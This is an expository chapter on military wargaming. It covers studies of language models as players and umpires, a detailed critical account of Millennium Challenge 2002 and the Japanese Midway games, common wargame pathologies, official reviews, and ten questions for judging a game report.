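According to *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne and Alloui-Cros found in 2025 that models had distinct and consistent styles over nearly 32,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them. *AI Arms and Influence* reports striking parallels among newer models in simulated nuclear crises. A designer who uses a model to play Red may therefore be testing a plan against that model's style rather than the enemy's, and should vary the model along with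 the game's other conditions.

Comparisons with people give similar results. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same US–China crisis. According to the summary in *AI Arms and Influence*, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to the scenario's wording, and did not distinguish well between different kinds of opponent.

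More recently, *Not Yet* (2026) compared people with models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields without seeing the opponent's choice. The people won, and their best entries put most of their force on five battlefields and a little on four others. The models' entries were legal and sensible but less well adjusted to what other entrants did. People also won when there were as many model entries as human ones. Blotto is far simpler than a wargame, and newer models may do better, but the result is still relevant because a Red player's job is to anticipate what people will do.

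*WGSR-Bench* (2025) tested a model-driven player on MiaoSuan, a Chinese wargame platform. Across 16 scenarios, it won an average of 19 per cent of its games against the platform's red demonstration player and 63 per cent against the blue one. The win rates for individual scenarios are all multiples of 10 per cent, which suggests about ten games per pairing. In one scenario the model lost every game against red and won every game against blue, so the scenario probably favoured one side heavily. A designer who had tested the model on only one side would have concluded that it was either very weak or very strong. These models are now old, but any player still needs to be tested on both sides.

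A model can also help write scenarios, and mistakes are easier to catch here because a person can check the scenario before anyone plays it. Cancian and colleagues give examples of mistakes to look for. A scenario for 2026 with 30 of the US Navy's newest carriers is impossible. One in which the whole carrier fleet turns up at once is possible, but it ignores the ships that are always in maintenance. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) instead uses scenarios to test models, varying the region of a simulated conflict to see whether their military decisions show regional bias.

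A model can umpire as fast as a person and give reasons for every ruling, but its ruling may change if someone rewords the move. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes using wargame umpires' practices to improve how AI systems grade other work. The same practices would help when a model umpires a game. A designer can give the model a written table of results, submit the same move several times in different words, and have a human umpire settle the cases where the rulings differ.

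## Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise with a scripted ending

Rules for deciding results are useful only if the people running a game let the results stand. In Millennium Challenge 2002, then the largest and most expensive simulation in American military history, the organisers overruled the most dramatic result and then scripted much of the rest. Most retellings follow the Red commander's version of events, as Zenko complains. The organisers also had reasons for what they did, which they argued in public at some length.

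### A test of faster war

U.S. Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the American services to fight together, wanted to know whether a future force could carry out "rapid decisive operations". Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, traced the idea to a request from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to finish in weeks what then took months. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002) gives the hypothesis that the American force of 2007 could carry out such operations against a determined enemy of 2007 if its headquarters used two methods. The first was an "operational net assessment", which describes an enemy's politics, economy and armed forces as one connected system. The second was effects-based operations, which meant choosing actions for their effect on the enemy's will and ability to resist.

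The exercise ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people. Live troops worked at nine sites and simulation staff at 17 others, and the simulation linked 42 computer models. Congress had ordered the event and required both live forces and simulation. The services added their own experiments, so the organisers had to examine 11 concepts, 27 joint initiatives and 46 service initiatives in three weeks. General Richard Myers, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the results to affect doctrine, training and organisation "like nothing else we've ever done", according to Nextgov's *Assessing the challenge* (2002).

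### The missiles in Unified Vision

General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, to lead Red. Van Riper had played Red in the command's previous large game, Unified Vision 2001, and had come away angry.

In that game Van Riper led a landlocked regional power with 21 ballistic missiles buried deep underground. At a crucial point, Zenko reports, the control group told him that Blue had destroyed all 21. Blue's commander had never known where they were, but the control group assumed that American sensors would be good enough to find them by then. The command was trying to find out how much better information would help, so the control group had assumed part of what the game was supposed to test. The command then told Congress that the game had supported effects-based operations. Van Riper objected and was promised that the next year's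 game would be honest free play.

People at the command remembered Unified Vision more fondly. Myers describes it as a step towards a mature concept, and Cash said it produced the real surprises, mostly about how commanders and staffs share information. Both versions could be true, because a staff can learn a lot about its own communications in a game that hands it the enemy's missiles. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) makes the more serious charge that independent analysts wanted to scrap the main concepts after smaller tests, and that the command then got rid of the analysts. Anderson and Dilegge, who had both worked on a Pentagon red team, don't name the analysts or cite a document.

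### Why Red struck first

The 2002 exercise was set in 2007, in a Middle Eastern country with a weak government. Van Riper played a rogue general who controlled the south and held some disputed islands. He had a staff of 90, and Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, who led Blue, had 350. Shortly before the start, Kernan told reporters that the exercise was free play and that Red could win.

Van Riper set out his reasoning in a secret report dated 12 August 2002, three days before the exercise ended. Nate Jones, a researcher, requested its release in 2013, and the Pentagon declassified part of it eleven years later, according to the National Security Archive (2024). Van Riper was an interested party who saw little of Blue's side. But for most of the problems he reported, he rated how much they affected the experiment, and he called several of them minor, which makes his more serious complaints easier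 to believe.

Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, lists what his character knew. The United States had announced a policy of pre-emption, moved large forces into the Gulf, and then sent a declaration with eight demands and a deadline of 27 July. He had tried twice to open talks and failed. On 26 July he rehearsed an air attack over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to send, and Blue did not react. Early on 27 July a second group of amphibious ships came through the strait. He decided his only option was to strike first.

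The organisers had accidentally made this easier. In the 17 days between the last preparatory session and the start of play, they moved Blue's ships into the Gulf and barred Red from interfering. Red had wanted to lay mines and fire on American ships from unidentified merchant vessels. The ban protected Blue's ships on the way in, but it also left an aircraft carrier within Red's reach when the game began.

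Red fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from aircraft flying low without using their radios, while speedboats packed with explosives rushed the fleet. The volume of fire overwhelmed the ships' Aegis radar and missile system. Zenko puts the losses at 19 ships, including the carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships. Van Riper told him the attack was over in five or ten minutes.

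Other accounts, such as OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail*, give 16 ships. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare assessed the damage for Van Riper's report and concluded that Red had sunk major warships and amphibious ships. But the control group's official ruling during the exercise was that Blue had lost only four vessels, none of either type.

### Faults in the simulation

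Blue's defences did not get a fair test. In a press briefing published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan said that the real ships taking part off the American coast had to keep to the lanes set aside for training. The simulation copied their positions, which put the simulated fleet just off Red's shore. The Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon, where it had room to use its defences, and it complained bitterly to Kernan that it never fought this way.

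The other fault involved the ships' self-defence systems. The Navy's model was built for war on the open sea, and when the organisers ran it in a gulf full of civilian traffic, the simulated ships began shooting at airliners and merchant vessels. So the organisers turned off the ships' self-defences, which were still off when Red attacked.

Van Riper volunteered a third fault in his report. Because of the way the models were joined, Blue's ships could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. Once this was discovered, the naval officer removed every hit by such a missile and counted again. Blue's losses fell by one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*. This correction favours Blue, since it assumes that Blue would have stopped all the air-launched missiles. But it does not address the other two faults. Red might have sunk far fewer ships if the fleet had been farther out and all its defences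 had been working.

It is unclear whether Red exploited these faults. Kernan called Van Riper "a pretty slick fellow" who knew exactly when the organisers would have to do certain things, but Kernan was talking about chemical weapons and the timing of the landings. Van Riper says filters on his computers hid Blue's true positions and he had no link to the control group's data. He could have found the fleet by scouting, but he probably didn't know its defences were off.

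He did have one advantage over a real commander, because according to OODA Loop he had played in enough of these games to expect a reset after the first battle. A real general who committed his missiles, aircraft and boats in a single morning would normally have to face the American response with whatever was left.

Naval Gazing (2018), a naval blog, doubts that the speedboats would have been effective. Small craft bounce too much at speed to aim anti-aircraft missiles well, and helicopters destroyed a force of Iraqi boats in the Battle of Bubiyan. This is a good objection to the popular version of the story, in which suicide boats sink a carrier, but it matters less for the attack as a whole because Van Riper attributed most of Blue's losses to cruise missiles.

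The failure of Blue's operational net assessment did not depend on the simulation. The assessment was supposed to let Blue "see all, know all", in Cash's words, but it failed before Red fired anything. Cash, who could watch both sides, saw the attack coming while Blue's staff had no idea. Bell had sensed it, apparently from talking to other commanders over the new communications network. Van Riper quotes one of Blue's own intelligence summaries, dated 15 July, according to which Red's aircraft seemed to be training to hit an important American ship with several weapons at almost the same moment. Moving the fleet over the horizon would have reduced the damage, but the staff would have been just as surprised.

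Cash drew much the same conclusion. A reporter suggested that the Navy had failed a test of fighting in crowded coastal waters, an ability it said it wanted. Cash thought more of the blame belonged to the command's own concepts and to the organisers' insistence that the staff use new tools while planning in the old way.

### The case for refloating the fleet

Kernan told the control group to put the ships back because he had to go ahead with a landing by live troops. Paratroopers at Fort Bragg and Marines off San Diego had left their normal training for it and were waiting. He had the C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours, and the war in Afghanistan needed many of the same ships and planes. General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the decision by arguing that if Red killed him on the first day, the organisers could either leave him idle for the next 13 or revive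 him and get 13 more days of experiment.

The organisers were right to reset the game and continue. Sending thousands of people home in the first week would have wasted most of the money, and resetting a game does not erase what happened before the reset. The command's final report, as Zenko describes it, explains how Red surprised Blue and blames Blue for keeping to familiar tactics. Anderson and Dilegge are therefore at least partly wrong when they say that the control group broke a promise to include the lost battles in its analysis. They also recall that the organisers rebuilt the fleet several times, taking away more of Red's capabilities each time until Blue could hold its own, whereas Zenko describes a single refloating.

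Kernan's broader defence was that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for an exercise. In an exercise, he said, troops practise existing doctrine with the equipment they have, and commanders measure them against a standard. In an experiment, the organisers test a hypothesis about the future. The opponent may think freely, but the organisers limit his actions so that they can create the conditions they want to study. For example, to test whether a headquarters can plan a raid at short notice, they have to give it a reason for one. Cash added that Van Riper had confused an opposing force, which fights Blue, with a red team, which challenges the concept itself from the day someone starts writing it.

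The distinction explains why Red could not do as it liked. Otherwise it does little to defend the command, because testing a hypothesis requires a real chance of failure even more than training does. Cash said at the same briefing that he wanted concepts to fail and worked hard to make them fail. Kernan said he would rather test concepts in simulation alone, where the organisers can stop, reset and repeat. Anderson and Dilegge give nearly the same advice in the first of their six rules, which is never to combine a wargame, an experiment and a live exercise.

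### How the control group took over Red

The reset is the best-known intervention, but later ones did more to decide the outcome. Van Riper describes these, among others:

| When | What the organisers did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Barred Red from starting significant attacks between 2100 and 0900 | Too few people to run Blue's side overnight |
| After Red's first attack | Cut Blue's losses to four ships | Blue needed the others to continue |
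| 29 July | Began sending orders to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper | Blue had not yet made the landings possible |
| 29 July and 1 August | Refused to let Red use chemical weapons | Out of character; later, secrecy rules |
| 5 August | Told Red to surrender two of four islands | Blue lacked the numbers to attack all four |
| 5 to 9 August | Scripted the Red commander's location each day until his planned death | Blue could not find him |

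The night rule alone kept Red from attacking for half of every day. The organisers rewrote it twice in the first week. Zenko says that neither side could attack at night, but a message of 29 July, which Van Riper reproduces, allowed Blue to start fighting on land and forbade Red to do so. Van Riper thought the rewrites had little effect but that the basic restriction was much more harmful, because Red could not keep up the pressure around the clock.

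He describes the official ship losses as "re-engineered". The organisers first asked how many ships Blue needed and then worked out how many it had lost, which is the reverse of adjudication. By his account, they then did the same with air and land forces.

On 29 July, the organisers told Red which anti-aircraft units should switch on their radars so that Blue could find and bomb them. If the bombing did not destroy enough of them, the organisers would switch the rest off before the transport aircraft arrived. A message from the same day mentions "aligning numbers on the objectives" to get suitable ratios of forces. Van Riper told his staff to follow the chief of staff's orders and spent the rest of the exercise as an adviser.

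Red received two different explanations for the ban on chemical weapons, and the press heard a third. On 29 July Van Riper said he would use the nerve agent sarin if Blue invaded the mainland. The exercise director replied that Van Riper's character would not do this, but Van Riper said the character description he had been given clearly included it. When Red asked again on 1 August, it was told that Blue's response would involve information too secret for the exercise. Kernan told reporters that a real force would have waited for the chemicals to disperse or landed somewhere else, but he had neither the time nor another training area. Kernan's reason is the most convincing. If the organisers had given it at the time, everyone could have recorded that the landing faced no chemical weapons, instead of arguing about whether Van Riper's character would use them.

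Van Riper was less certain about the islands. He thought the organisers might have made Red too strong from the start, the net assessment might have failed to show Blue where to concentrate its forces, or the models might have left Red with too many troops. Letting the attack on all four islands go ahead would have shown that something was wrong, though not which of these was the cause.

The command eventually agreed with his main point. In its 752-page final report, which Zenko quotes, it concluded that the organisers had restricted Red's free play "to the point where the end state was scripted", which had guaranteed Blue's victory. It also acknowledged that the early rule changes had caused confusion and may have given Blue an advantage.

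### Claims that lost their support

Soon after the exercise, officials told reporters that it had validated every major concept. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, the general in charge of the air component reports that stealthy F/A-22 fighters and B-2 bombers got inside Red's air defences and "kicked down the door" for the forces behind them. The aircraft may have done some of this fairly, since the messages of 29 July list several types of Red missile as already destroyed. But after that date Red was switching on its radars under orders, so the aircraft can't be credited with finding them.

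Blue's defence against ballistic missiles had an even weaker basis. Its ships fired 117 interceptors during the exercise. The scenario was set in 2007, but the Navy did not expect its first 50 suitable missiles until 2008. Even if all 50 had arrived early, 67 of the missiles Blue fired would not have existed. Someone could have caught this during the exercise by checking the number fired against the planned stock.

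The organisers also made the evidence for the net assessment less reliable. On 1 August Bell cited a planned special forces raid as a sign that the method worked. By Van Riper's account, the intelligence for the raid had come directly from a cell in the control group, and someone later worked backwards to link it to the net assessment's database.

Van Riper's judgement of the later play has the same weakness. He complains that Blue's campaign was neither rapid nor decisive, because Blue took 23 days to bring in forces and begin its offensive, and Red still held the southern mainland at the end. But if the organisers decided who won each fight after 29 July, Red's survival is no better evidence than Blue's victories.

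Claims about Blue's own headquarters were better supported, because they depended little on what Red did. A real staff used its equipment for three weeks, which was a fair trial. Kernan described a communications system, built for about $500,000, that kept Bell in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders while he flew across the country. Bell lost contact for only about 15 minutes, while moving from the aircraft to his command ship. A permanent team of 55 specialists had also helped III Corps, Bell's headquarters, take over on less than two weeks' notice after the original choice went to Afghanistan. Even Van Riper accepted that the event might have helped with training and developing procedures.

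By September Kernan was recommending only two of his four main concepts, and he said of effects-based operations, "it ain't ready yet". Myers wrote that the joint force could not yet carry out rapid decisive operations on the scale desired, but would be able to within the decade if it followed the command's recommendations. The exercise could have tested that forecast only if Red had been free to prove it wrong. Bell, who had lost the fleet, became an enthusiast for red teams and estimates that he later set up at least 20.

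### The exercise in arguments about the 2026 war

The exercise drew attention again when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. HotAir's *America Lost An Infamous Wargame To Iran. That’s Why We’re Winning Now* (2026) says the story was all over Reddit and X within days. It also credits the 2002 defeat with helping American forces prepare. Supporting that claim would require evidence of which tactics or weapons the Navy changed because of the exercise.

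In May, Just Security's *What A War Game Already Told Us About Iran* drew the opposite lesson. Its best evidence is a warning in the command's final report that an enemy with no diplomatic way out may attack first, but Iran did not attack first in 2026. The article also emphasizes that Red's government survived even a rigged game. This is weak evidence about Iran, because the people rigging the game decided what survived.

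The fighting at sea was not much like the first attack either. CIMSEC's *Iran War Series* (2026) reports that by late June, American ships had stopped nearly all the Iranian cruise missiles, drones and small boats sent against them. The Strait of Hormuz was still closed to normal shipping. Iran only had to make tanker crews afraid to sail, which did not require sinking a fleet.

Other games had given a much clearer warning of this. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, quotes former officials who had played through a war with Iran many times over the years and repeatedly concluded that Iran would respond to a major American attack by closing the strait. The method was harder to foresee. Pentagon planners assumed Iran would rely on mines, which would also have stopped its own tankers, but Iran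 mostly used drones and missiles fired from the shore.

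## How wargames go wrong and how to notice it

Millennium Challenge 2002 is easier to criticise than most wargames because the Red commander wrote down what the organisers did to him. Usually the only record is a report by the people who ran the game, so readers have to work out what may have gone wrong.

Weuve and colleagues, from the research organisation CNA and the US Naval War College, wrote a guide to wargame failures in 2004. They define a wargame pathology as the reason a game fails to meet an objective that a game could have met. A game can therefore be free of pathologies even if Blue loses. The same is true of a game that exists to promote an idea, because they accept that winning support for a doctrine can be a realistic objective. A reader therefore needs to know a game's objective before relying on its result.

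### Checking a game element by element

The guide began as a list of five pathologies that Rubel had seen at the college. His colleague Stephen Downes-Martin expanded it, and the group settled on 21. But a list of remembered failures leaves out any that nobody has noticed yet, so they switched to going through the elements that every professional game has and asking how each could fail:

| Element | What it covers | One way it can fail |
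|---|---|---|
| Objectives | What the sponsor wants from the game | No game could provide it |
| Scenario | Starting situation, goals and resources | Players "win" by starting a world war, because nobody told them not to |
| Database | Forces, capabilities and geography | Players don't trust the figures |
| Models | Calculations that turn moves into results | A rough air-combat model from a supply game decides a game about air combat |
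| Rules and procedures | Order of play and method of adjudication | Players do something that no rule covers |
| Infrastructure | Rooms, computers and networks | An office network stands in for a worldwide one and works too well |
| Participants | Players, controllers and observers | A junior officer plays the president and thinks only about tactics |
| Analysis | Working out what happened and why | The sponsor reads the first quick summary and nothing else |
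| Culture and environment | Habits and loyalties of the people involved | Officers avoid moves that their own service dislikes |
| Audience | Everyone who will read the results | Players hold back because the report is going to Congress |

Some faults in a wargame matter only once a player finds them. In NAVTAG, a US Navy computer training game, one naval officer kept his radars off until the program switched from two-minute turns to 30-second turns. He knew the switch meant missiles were coming, so he turned on his radars and fired at the missiles. An analyst who saw only the results would have mistaken his use of this flaw for good timing.

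### Discussions that people call wargames

Rubel thinks the most basic failure is calling a discussion a wargame. Wargamers call this a BOGSAT, for "bunch of guys sitting around a table". Sometimes the objectives are too vague to build a game around, so the designers hold a seminar instead. In other cases the sponsor wants to control the outcome, so his staff do the planning and evaluation beforehand and invite chosen people to discuss the results.

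You can usually tell from the report whether a wargame was really just a discussion. A game produces events, such as a plan, a decision or a battle, while a discussion produces only remarks. For example, "Sixty vehicles were still on the near bank at 0330" describes an event, while "Participants agreed that the bridge at Hallow was a concern" is only a remark. If a report attributes a finding to the game but contains only remarks, the participants held a discussion rather than a game.

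Designers can clarify vague objectives by questioning the sponsor. Rubel doubts that anyone can eliminate the desire for control while large budgets and careers depend on the results. He suggests that the Pentagon, or Congress if necessary, appoint a kind of inspector general to observe major games and criticise them publicly or privately.

### The hand wave

In Rubel's example of a hand wave, umpires let a brigade of US Marines join up at sea with equipment stored on other ships, though nobody has shown that this is possible. The umpires may be thinking too broadly to include the supply calculations, or they may be short of time.

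Haffa and Patton (2001) had been players and assessors in the US services' annual games. In *Wargames*, they describe an Air Force game in which the computers crashed and both sides made unexpected choices, so the modellers fell far behind. The lead assessor turned to what they call the "MSU" model, for "make stuff up". He used computer runs from before the game to estimate the damage from a huge cruise missile attack, and his estimate somewhat favoured Blue. The assessors explained the reasoning the next morning.

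The second game tested whether a small fighter force at primitive forward bases could stop an armoured advance. The assessors assumed that the force's anti-tank munitions would nearly always work as advertised. Research at RAND earlier that year had suggested that a clever enemy in difficult terrain might cut their effectiveness to a fraction of the advertised level. If a munition destroys its target a third as often as expected, the force needs three times as many, and nobody checked whether aircraft could deliver the extra ones. The game's finding was that the concept worked. This hand wave did more harm than the first because the senior players didn't know about it.

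Hand waves are sometimes justified, for instance in a game about equipment that doesn't exist yet. Rubel recommends that the game director make umpires record every major assumption behind their rulings. Analysts can then trace a result to its assumptions and decline to draw a conclusion from it. If a report has no such record, the convenient results are the first ones to doubt.

### Old assumptions in the software

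In a game for war college students, Rubel's staff used a RAND simulation called RSAS to decide the results of moves. Blue's air commanders kept complaining that their aircraft achieved too little. After a long search, the staff found that the program gave Blue's tactical aircraft 25 per cent effectiveness at night. The rule dated from before pilots had infrared imaging and night-vision goggles, and it had survived years of updates because programmers reuse old code. If a force flew half its missions at night and was fully effective by day, the rule would make it seem about five-eighths as strong as it was.

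Nobody knows how many earlier studies contained the same error. Losing players often blame the model, so their complaints are weak evidence, but repeated complaints about the same result from people who know the equipment are a good reason to check the model. Before the game, a designer can also run the same attack at noon and at midnight and see whether the difference in results makes sense.

Weuve and colleagues point out that when nobody can inspect a model, players may reject correct results and controllers may accept wrong ones. Haffa and Patton want game displays to show how much confidence to place in each figure.

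### Information that players should have had

Commanders in war lack information because the enemy hides it or reports get lost. In a wargame, they may also lack it because an umpire is busy. Rubel describes umpires who tell Blue's commander what percentage of his force he has lost and where his units are, but not why the attack failed. A real commander would ask his subordinates, but the player is told to stay out of the "tactical weeds", so he has to guess and may repeat the mistake.

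In another game, a shared electronic map used a single symbol for several similar Red units, but the players didn't know this. When Blue destroyed some of these units, the overworked umpires announced it by text chat but left the map unchanged. Blue's commanders noticed the contradiction and stopped trusting the map altogether. Anyone studying how commanders use shared maps would have learned only about a defect in the game.

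Some gaps in a player's knowledge are realistic rather than faults in the game. In a naval game that Haffa and Patton describe, Blue's commander kept out of shallow water for fear of mines and submarines. There were none, but a real admiral might not have known that either. Designers can distinguish realistic gaps from faults by listing beforehand what each player needs to know to make decisions, and which parts of it the enemy could plausibly conceal. When a decision in a report looks foolish, it helps to check what the player had been told.

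### Skipped time

A military wargame usually has to end on a fixed day because the players' time is expensive. When play runs late, the director often skips to the next phase, and the umpires then have to assume all the decisions the players would have made in between.

If a game of the crossing at Hallow skipped from 0200 to 0415, it could leave out the traffic jam at the bridge and resume with both battalions ready to attack the ridge. In a report, this shows up as a gap in the timeline, especially if a force starts the new phase in better condition than it ended the last.

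Some designers avoid the problem by dividing a game into separate episodes with fixed starting positions. Rubel warns that these often turn into discussions, because nothing the players do in one episode affects the next. He would rather stop some games before they have met every objective and schedule another to continue from the same point, because finishing on time doesn't make bad results useful.

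### Weak analysis

Downes-Martin estimates that 90 per cent of the data from a game is in the players' heads, and that analysts lose it unless they collect it immediately. Without that data, they know what the players did but not why, and their report tends to contain generalities or claims that go well beyond the evidence. A discussion straight after play helps only if someone runs it methodically, since otherwise it mostly collects opinions.

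Weuve and colleagues compare good analysis of a game to history, because both explain how particular decisions led to particular events. They treat the conclusion "the game validated the concept" as a symptom of failure, and expect a game to raise issues for further study.

Good analysis is also useless if the sponsor rejects it. In 1996 the Pentagon began Dynamic Commitment, a series of games to support a review of US strategy and forces. The games used about 50 situations drawn from past operations and current plans. They showed that a few specialised units, such as the Navy's EA-6B electronic warfare aircraft, would struggle if one crisis followed another. The review acknowledged the heavy demand but argued that the Pentagon was managing it well. Haffa and Patton write that the same aircraft were stretched to their limits during the air war over Kosovo in 1999. A reader could have noticed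 the disagreement before the war by comparing the games' findings with the review.

### Pressure from superiors, players and sponsors

Many of these failures are easier to understand when you know who wanted a particular result. Downes-Martin (2012), in *Your boss, players and sponsor*, borrows three warning signs from a book on scientific fraud. The scientists who committed fraud thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expected to reproduce an experiment exactly. All three can apply to a wargame about an important question. A dishonest sponsor would therefore be hard to catch, though this doesn't mean that most sponsors cheat.

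Superiors and senior players often interfere in games, with good intentions. Downes-Martin watched a retired three-star officer leading a group of players redesign a game during play. The game director lacked the skill and courage to object, and the changes seriously damaged the results for the sponsor, a serving four-star officer.

He recommends starting with an hour-long interview in which the director asks the sponsor four questions:

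1. What do you want?
2. Why do you want it?
3. Why don't you have it?
4. When are you rotating out of here?

The director keeps asking the sponsor why each answer matters, then writes one to three pages of objectives for the sponsor to sign or correct. The director also asks how long the sponsor will stay in the job, because a sponsor who leaves in three months may never use the results. The director needs to talk to the sponsor directly, as well as to the staff. One sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin what the top priority was, but he refused to proceed until he had met the sponsor, who flatly contradicted them.

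Senior players should agree to the game's design before they join. If the director's superiors still order a change during play, Downes-Martin advises the director to explain the likely damage, make the change, and record who ordered it and what effect it had. A large game seldom runs exactly as its designers intended, so a report that lists such changes is generally more trustworthy than one that lists none.

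### The Japanese games before Midway

In the best-known case of interference, Japanese naval officers aboard the battleship *Yamato* played through Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's Midway plan from 1 to 4 May 1942. The plan was to seize Midway, an American atoll, and destroy the US carriers that came to defend it. Yamamoto's chief of staff, Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, presided over the game.

*You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (Naval War College Museum, 2021) retells and then questions the usual story, in which Red sent bombers from Midway against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and ruled that nine bombs had hit, sinking the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the nine hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* stayed sunk but reappeared in a later game about the next operation. In the real battle a month later, American aircraft sank both ships and two other Japanese carriers.

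The story comes from a book that Mitsuo Fuchida, the pilot who led the attack on Pearl Harbor, wrote with Masatake Okumiya after the war. Historians have found several false claims in it. For instance, Fuchida wrote that Japanese aircraft were minutes from taking off when the American dive bombers arrived at Midway, but official records show that the Japanese aircraft were still in their hangars. The museum says that no other account corroborates his version of the dice roll. Hanson (2016), in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, identifies Okumiya as the umpire whose ruling Ugaki overturned. If so, Okumiya was also a witness, but he was hardly impartial, and the book he shared with Fuchida doesn't provide independent confirmation.

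Ugaki may also have been right about the bombs. B-17 bombers from Midway attacked the carriers in June and hit nothing, because high-altitude bombers could rarely hit a moving ship. The museum considers his decision sound for this reason. But Ugaki could not have known the result in May, and by the museum's account he was relying instead on a belief that the Americans would not be so aggressive and that his carriers could defend themselves.

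Hanson describes a more damaging ruling. Red's carriers turned up earlier than expected and attacked the Japanese carriers from the flank. An umpire declared this impossible, moved Red's ships and replayed the turn, although the Red player pleaded with him in tears. In June the American carriers attacked at about the same time and place.

At the end of the game, Yamamoto asked what the carriers would do if the American fleet ambushed them while their aircraft were attacking Midway. Minoru Genda, the carrier force's air officer, replied with a slogan that loosely means "We'll wipe them out!" Yamamoto told the force to keep half its level bombers in reserve, armed with torpedoes. But the plan hardly changed, and Hanson says the force did not follow the order.

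After the defeat, Ugaki wrote in his diary that the Japanese had become conceited. He admitted that they had not studied what to do if enemy aircraft appeared on a flank during an attack, although this "had worried me greatly". The diary is better evidence than Fuchida's book because Ugaki wrote it within days and it reflects badly on him. Historians can therefore doubt the dice roll and still accept the main criticism, that the right question came up in the game and the planners did not answer it.

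The same navy had done much better eight months earlier. In a September 1941 game of the attack on Pearl Harbor, Red, led by Captain Kanji Ogawa, a former naval attaché in Washington, disrupted both waves of aircraft and sank two Japanese carriers. The planners then changed the route, bringing the carriers in from the north with a fast overnight run. Hanson attributes the difference to a string of victories between the two games, which had left Yamamoto unwilling to let anyone test his plan.

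### Why cyber games are hard to umpire

An umpire can look up how often bombers hit ships, but comparable figures for attacks on computer networks are hard to find. The Atlantic Council's *Pathologies of Obfuscation* explains that networks change constantly, while the Pacific Ocean works much the same way in every game. For example, the financial sector moved rapidly towards cloud computing between the Naval War College's 2017 game about critical infrastructure and its 2019 rerun. A software update can also make an attack useless overnight.

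There is no agreed set of figures for what cyberweapons do. Security companies hold detailed data about attacks on their clients, and the Pentagon keeps its own in separate, highly classified programmes. Even the experts in a wargame's control group may know only their own specialities, so they often have to invent an effect on the spot.

Designers can limit the damage by including only a few agencies and letting umpires discuss effects openly with the players. Some give players menus or cards that list the available attacks. CSIS's Taiwan game has a similarly open rule, under which a cyberattack cuts a port's capacity by 20 per cent. That figure can't be shown to be right, but anyone can see it and rerun the game with 40 per cent instead.

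### What official reviews have found

In February 2015 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, complained that the Pentagon's wargaming had atrophied and ordered a revival. That June, according to Hanson, the defense secretary's office found that the war plans it received lacked detail on assumptions, resources, decision points and risk. Many more games followed, but *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that these games were largely uncoordinated and that many led to reports based on bad data and shaped by bias.

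Officials made similar complaints to GAO for its 2023 review. Contractors have a financial reason to please sponsors, and one regional command suspected that an aerospace company had used a game to promote systems it was selling. Staff who work under the sponsor may avoid embarrassing him. The Naval War College's staff are outside their sponsors' chain of command and can resist pressure more easily, but they can meet only about 40 per cent of the demand for their games.

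Outside organisations sometimes lack expertise. One research centre could not properly judge players' moves because it did not know about certain underwater capabilities. Others have had trouble getting classified data, and officials said that not having it can make a game's results less realistic. The Pentagon had a database of past games, but most sponsors did not have to add theirs, and several of the services' own wargamers had never heard of it. No service had standard qualifications for wargamers, and several organisations struggled to find people who could play Red well. These problems existed despite plenty of advice. GAO counted ten guides to good wargaming in use, with 13 principles in common.

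The Pentagon agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations. GAO now lists three as complete, all on training and qualifications in the Navy, Air Force and Space Force. The Navy set requirements for game directors, developers and analysts in 2023, and the Naval War College added a two-week introductory course in 2026. The other seven remain open, including those on sharing data and on the risks of using outside providers, and the Pentagon had sent GAO no update on them as of December 2025. In November 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered mandatory wargames at the senior military colleges, according to a department announcement carried by Newsroom America. More officers will have experience of wargames, but it is still hard to compare one game with another.

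### Ten questions to put to a game report

A reader can answer most of these questions from CSIS's report on Taiwan, so outsiders can find mistakes in it. Many reports will leave several unanswered, but the people who ran the game should be able to answer those.

1. **What did the sponsor want to learn?** Check that a game could have provided it.
2. **What happened?** Look for times, positions, losses and decisions, and set aside what people merely said.
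3. **Who played Red, and what did the organisers forbid?** A ban may be reasonable, but the game then says nothing about the forbidden move.
4. **How did the umpires decide results?** Ask for the rules, or at least the few figures that mattered most.
5. **What succeeded without a calculation?** Start with transport, supplies and equipment that doesn't exist yet.
6. **What did the commanders know when they made the main decisions?** Separate what the enemy hid from what the umpires forgot to mention.
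7. **Did the game skip any time?** If so, find out who decided what had happened in between.
8. **Who changed a rule or a result during play?** The report should give the original result as well as the reason for changing it.
9. **Who paid for the game, and who ran it?** Consider what each would have lost if it had gone the other way.
10. **What went badly for the sponsor's side, and what changed in the plan afterwards?** After the game aboard the *Yamato*, almost nothing did.

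## Rehearsing with the people who must carry out the plan

A staff can calculate, criticise and wargame a plan without consulting the drivers and sergeants who must carry it out. In a rehearsal, those people practise the plan and may discover that someone has misread an order, that nobody present has the authority to make a decision, or that two units intend to use the same ground.

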